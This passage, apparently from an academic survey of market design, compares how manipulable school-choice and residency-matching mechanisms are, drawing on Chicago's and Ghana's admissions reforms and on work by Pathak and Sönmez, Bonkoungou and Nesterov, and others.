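The Boston mechanism fails the condition, even though honesty is an equilibrium when students believe that the others' lists are uniformly random. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"*, give an example with two schools, A and B, that each have places for one-sixth of the students. Two-thirds of the students list A first and one-third list B first, so both schools fill up in the first round. A student who lists A first has a 1 in 4 chance of getting in, while a student who lists B first has a 1 in 2 chance. Anyone who prefers A but values B more than half as much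 does better by listing B first. This holds however large the market is, and students need to know only how popular the schools are to take advantage of it.

Azevedo and Budish cite evidence that real participants misreport their preferences under the Boston mechanism and every other mechanism they classify as manipulable in the large. But a mechanism can avoid that classification trivially. Any voting rule that treats voters alike does so, because one vote almost never matters in a large election.

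### Comparing mechanisms without a distribution

In autumn 2009, about 14,000 applicants had submitted lists for the 3,040 places at Chicago's nine selective high schools when officials noticed that high-scoring students were missing out because of the order in which they had listed the schools. The district had used a version of the Boston mechanism with at most four choices. It asked everyone to submit a new list and switched to serial dictatorship in order of test score, still limited to four choices.

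Students could manipulate the new mechanism too. A student whose four listed schools all fill with higher-scoring students gets no place, but might have gotten one by listing a less popular school. In *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, Pathak and Sönmez (2013) call one mechanism "more manipulable" than another if someone can gain by misreporting preferences under it in every profile where someone can under the other, and also in at least one profile where nobody can under the other.

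Pathak and Sönmez (2013) proved that Chicago's old mechanism was more manipulable than its replacement, meaning that it could be manipulated at every preference profile where the replacement could, and at some others. They also proved that deferred acceptance becomes less manipulable in this sense when students may list more schools, as Ghana allowed when it went from three choices to four in 2007 and to six in 2008. These results do not depend on any model of preferences, because if every profile that is manipulable under one mechanism is also manipulable under another, the first cannot be manipulable more often under any distribution of preferences.

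The comparison does not show how much less frequent manipulable profiles are, or how many students can gain in each one. Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2021), in *Comparing school choice and college admissions mechanisms by their strategic accessibility*, point out that leaving out the number of students matters in Chicago, where most students prefer the same five elite schools. Competition for these schools is so strong that at least one student can gain under each mechanism, old or new, so the comparison shows no difference between the two in such profiles.

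Their alternative considers each student and school separately. A school is "strategically accessible" to a student if, in at least one profile, the student could get into it through a profitable lie. Their example assumes that each school has 400 places and that all students prefer every elite school to every non-elite school. With about 10,000 applicants, the results are as follows.

| Mechanism | Students who never need to lie | Students who can never get into an elite school through a profitable lie |
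|---|---|---|
| Boston, four choices | Top 400 | 4% |
| Serial dictatorship, four choices | Top 1,600 | 16% |
| Serial dictatorship, six choices | Top 2,400 | 100% |

(The paper gives 24 percent in the second row, but 1,600 is 16 percent of 10,000.) The last figure is 100 percent because six choices are enough to list all five elite schools honestly.

Bonkoungou and Nesterov proved that Chicago's two reforms, and similar ones in Denver, Ghana and England, reduced strategic accessibility. They also found a counterexample to one of Pathak and Sönmez's results about England, where some schools had given priority to students who listed them first. When only some schools in an area did this, banning the practice did not always make the mechanism less manipulable in Pathak and Sönmez's sense.

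Strategic accessibility is also limited, because it does not measure how often a lie works. A school counts as accessible whether the lie works in half of all profiles or in only one out of 10¹³¹.

### Worst cases with random noise

Smoothed analysis is a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) explains that Spielman and Teng introduced it in 2004 because the distributions used in average-case analysis may be unrealistic. The analyst starts from the worst case, adds a little random noise and measures the average result. If the bad result disappears, it depended on a coincidence that is unlikely to occur in practice.

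In matching, *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms* (2017) applies this method to random serial dictatorship. Gao and Zhang report that with a little noise, the mechanism's worst-case share of the highest possible total utility stays above a fixed constant instead of shrinking like 1/√n. But this result is about welfare and can't show how noise affects manipulation, because random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof.

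How often a stable mechanism can be manipulated after noise is added to preferences would depend on the kind of noise. Suppose a market consists of separate copies of the two-by-two market from the proof of Roth's theorem, so that everyone has two stable partners, and each participant then has a 10 percent chance of swapping their two choices. A copy still has two stable matchings if nobody swaps or if all four do, which has probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 66 percent. About two-thirds of the programs could therefore still gain when applicants propose, however large the market is, because this noise changes individual lists but leaves the copies separate.

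### When only frequencies are left to compare

Pathak and Sönmez's comparison cannot rank one stable mechanism above another when programs can misreport their preferences. Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2023), in *Incentives in matching markets*, proved that all stable mechanisms are then manipulable in exactly the same profiles. With one place per program, this follows from the test based on stable partners. If there is only one stable matching, nobody can gain by misreporting under any stable mechanism. If there are several, every stable matching leaves at least one participant without their best stable partner, and that participant can gain by truncating their list.

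A designer who wants a stable mechanism must therefore compare mechanisms by how many participants can gain from manipulation, or how often. Bonkoungou and Nesterov proved that in every profile, applicant-proposing deferred acceptance minimizes the total number of applicants and schools that can gain, among stable mechanisms. They concede that this total is "arguably an arbitrary criterion", since applicants and schools may differ in their ability to manipulate.

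A short argument gives the result when each program has one place. Suppose the mechanism matches an applicant and a program that each have other stable partners. If the program is not the applicant's best stable partner, the applicant can gain by manipulating. If it is, the applicant is the program's worst stable partner, so the program can gain. At least one member of every such pair can therefore gain, and when applicants propose, only the program can. The same number of participants can gain when programs propose, but a compromise between the two matchings can double that number, because both members of a pair may then be able to gain.

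Roth and Peranson defend calculating such numbers by comparing market design to building bridges. Simple physics gives the shape of a suspension bridge's cables, but engineers must also work out whether metal fatigue, wind and waves are negligible or will bring the bridge down. Theorists had similarly shown that couples and linked positions could cause serious problems in the residency match, but their counterexamples did not show how large the problems would be.

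Counts of people who could gain also tend to overstate the danger, because finding a profitable lie takes information. Roth and Rothblum (1999), in *Truncation Strategies in Matching Markets*, showed that a worker who knows little about other participants' preferences cannot gain by reversing two acceptable firms on their list. If nothing the worker knows distinguishes the two firms, reversing them only gives the less-liked firm the better chance. Truncation can still help, and it may not require knowing anyone else's list. For example, Coles and Shorrer found that drastic truncations were best in large uniform markets.

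Lack of information also limits manipulation in mechanisms other than deferred acceptance. A 2008 article, also called *Truncation Strategies in Matching Markets*, extends Roth and Rothblum's result to all priority mechanisms, which match pairs in order of how highly they rank each other. Some British medical markets used priority mechanisms, and Azevedo and Budish cite surveys in which Roth found that these mechanisms performed poorly.

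Participants in real markets usually have some information about others' preferences, and mechanisms differ in how much of it a participant needs to manipulate them. Under the Boston mechanism, parents who know which schools are popular can often gain by misreporting their preferences. When applicants propose under deferred acceptance and lists are short, a program that wants to manipulate usually has to predict where a rejection chain will end, so it would need to know the lists of the particular applicants and programs along the chain.
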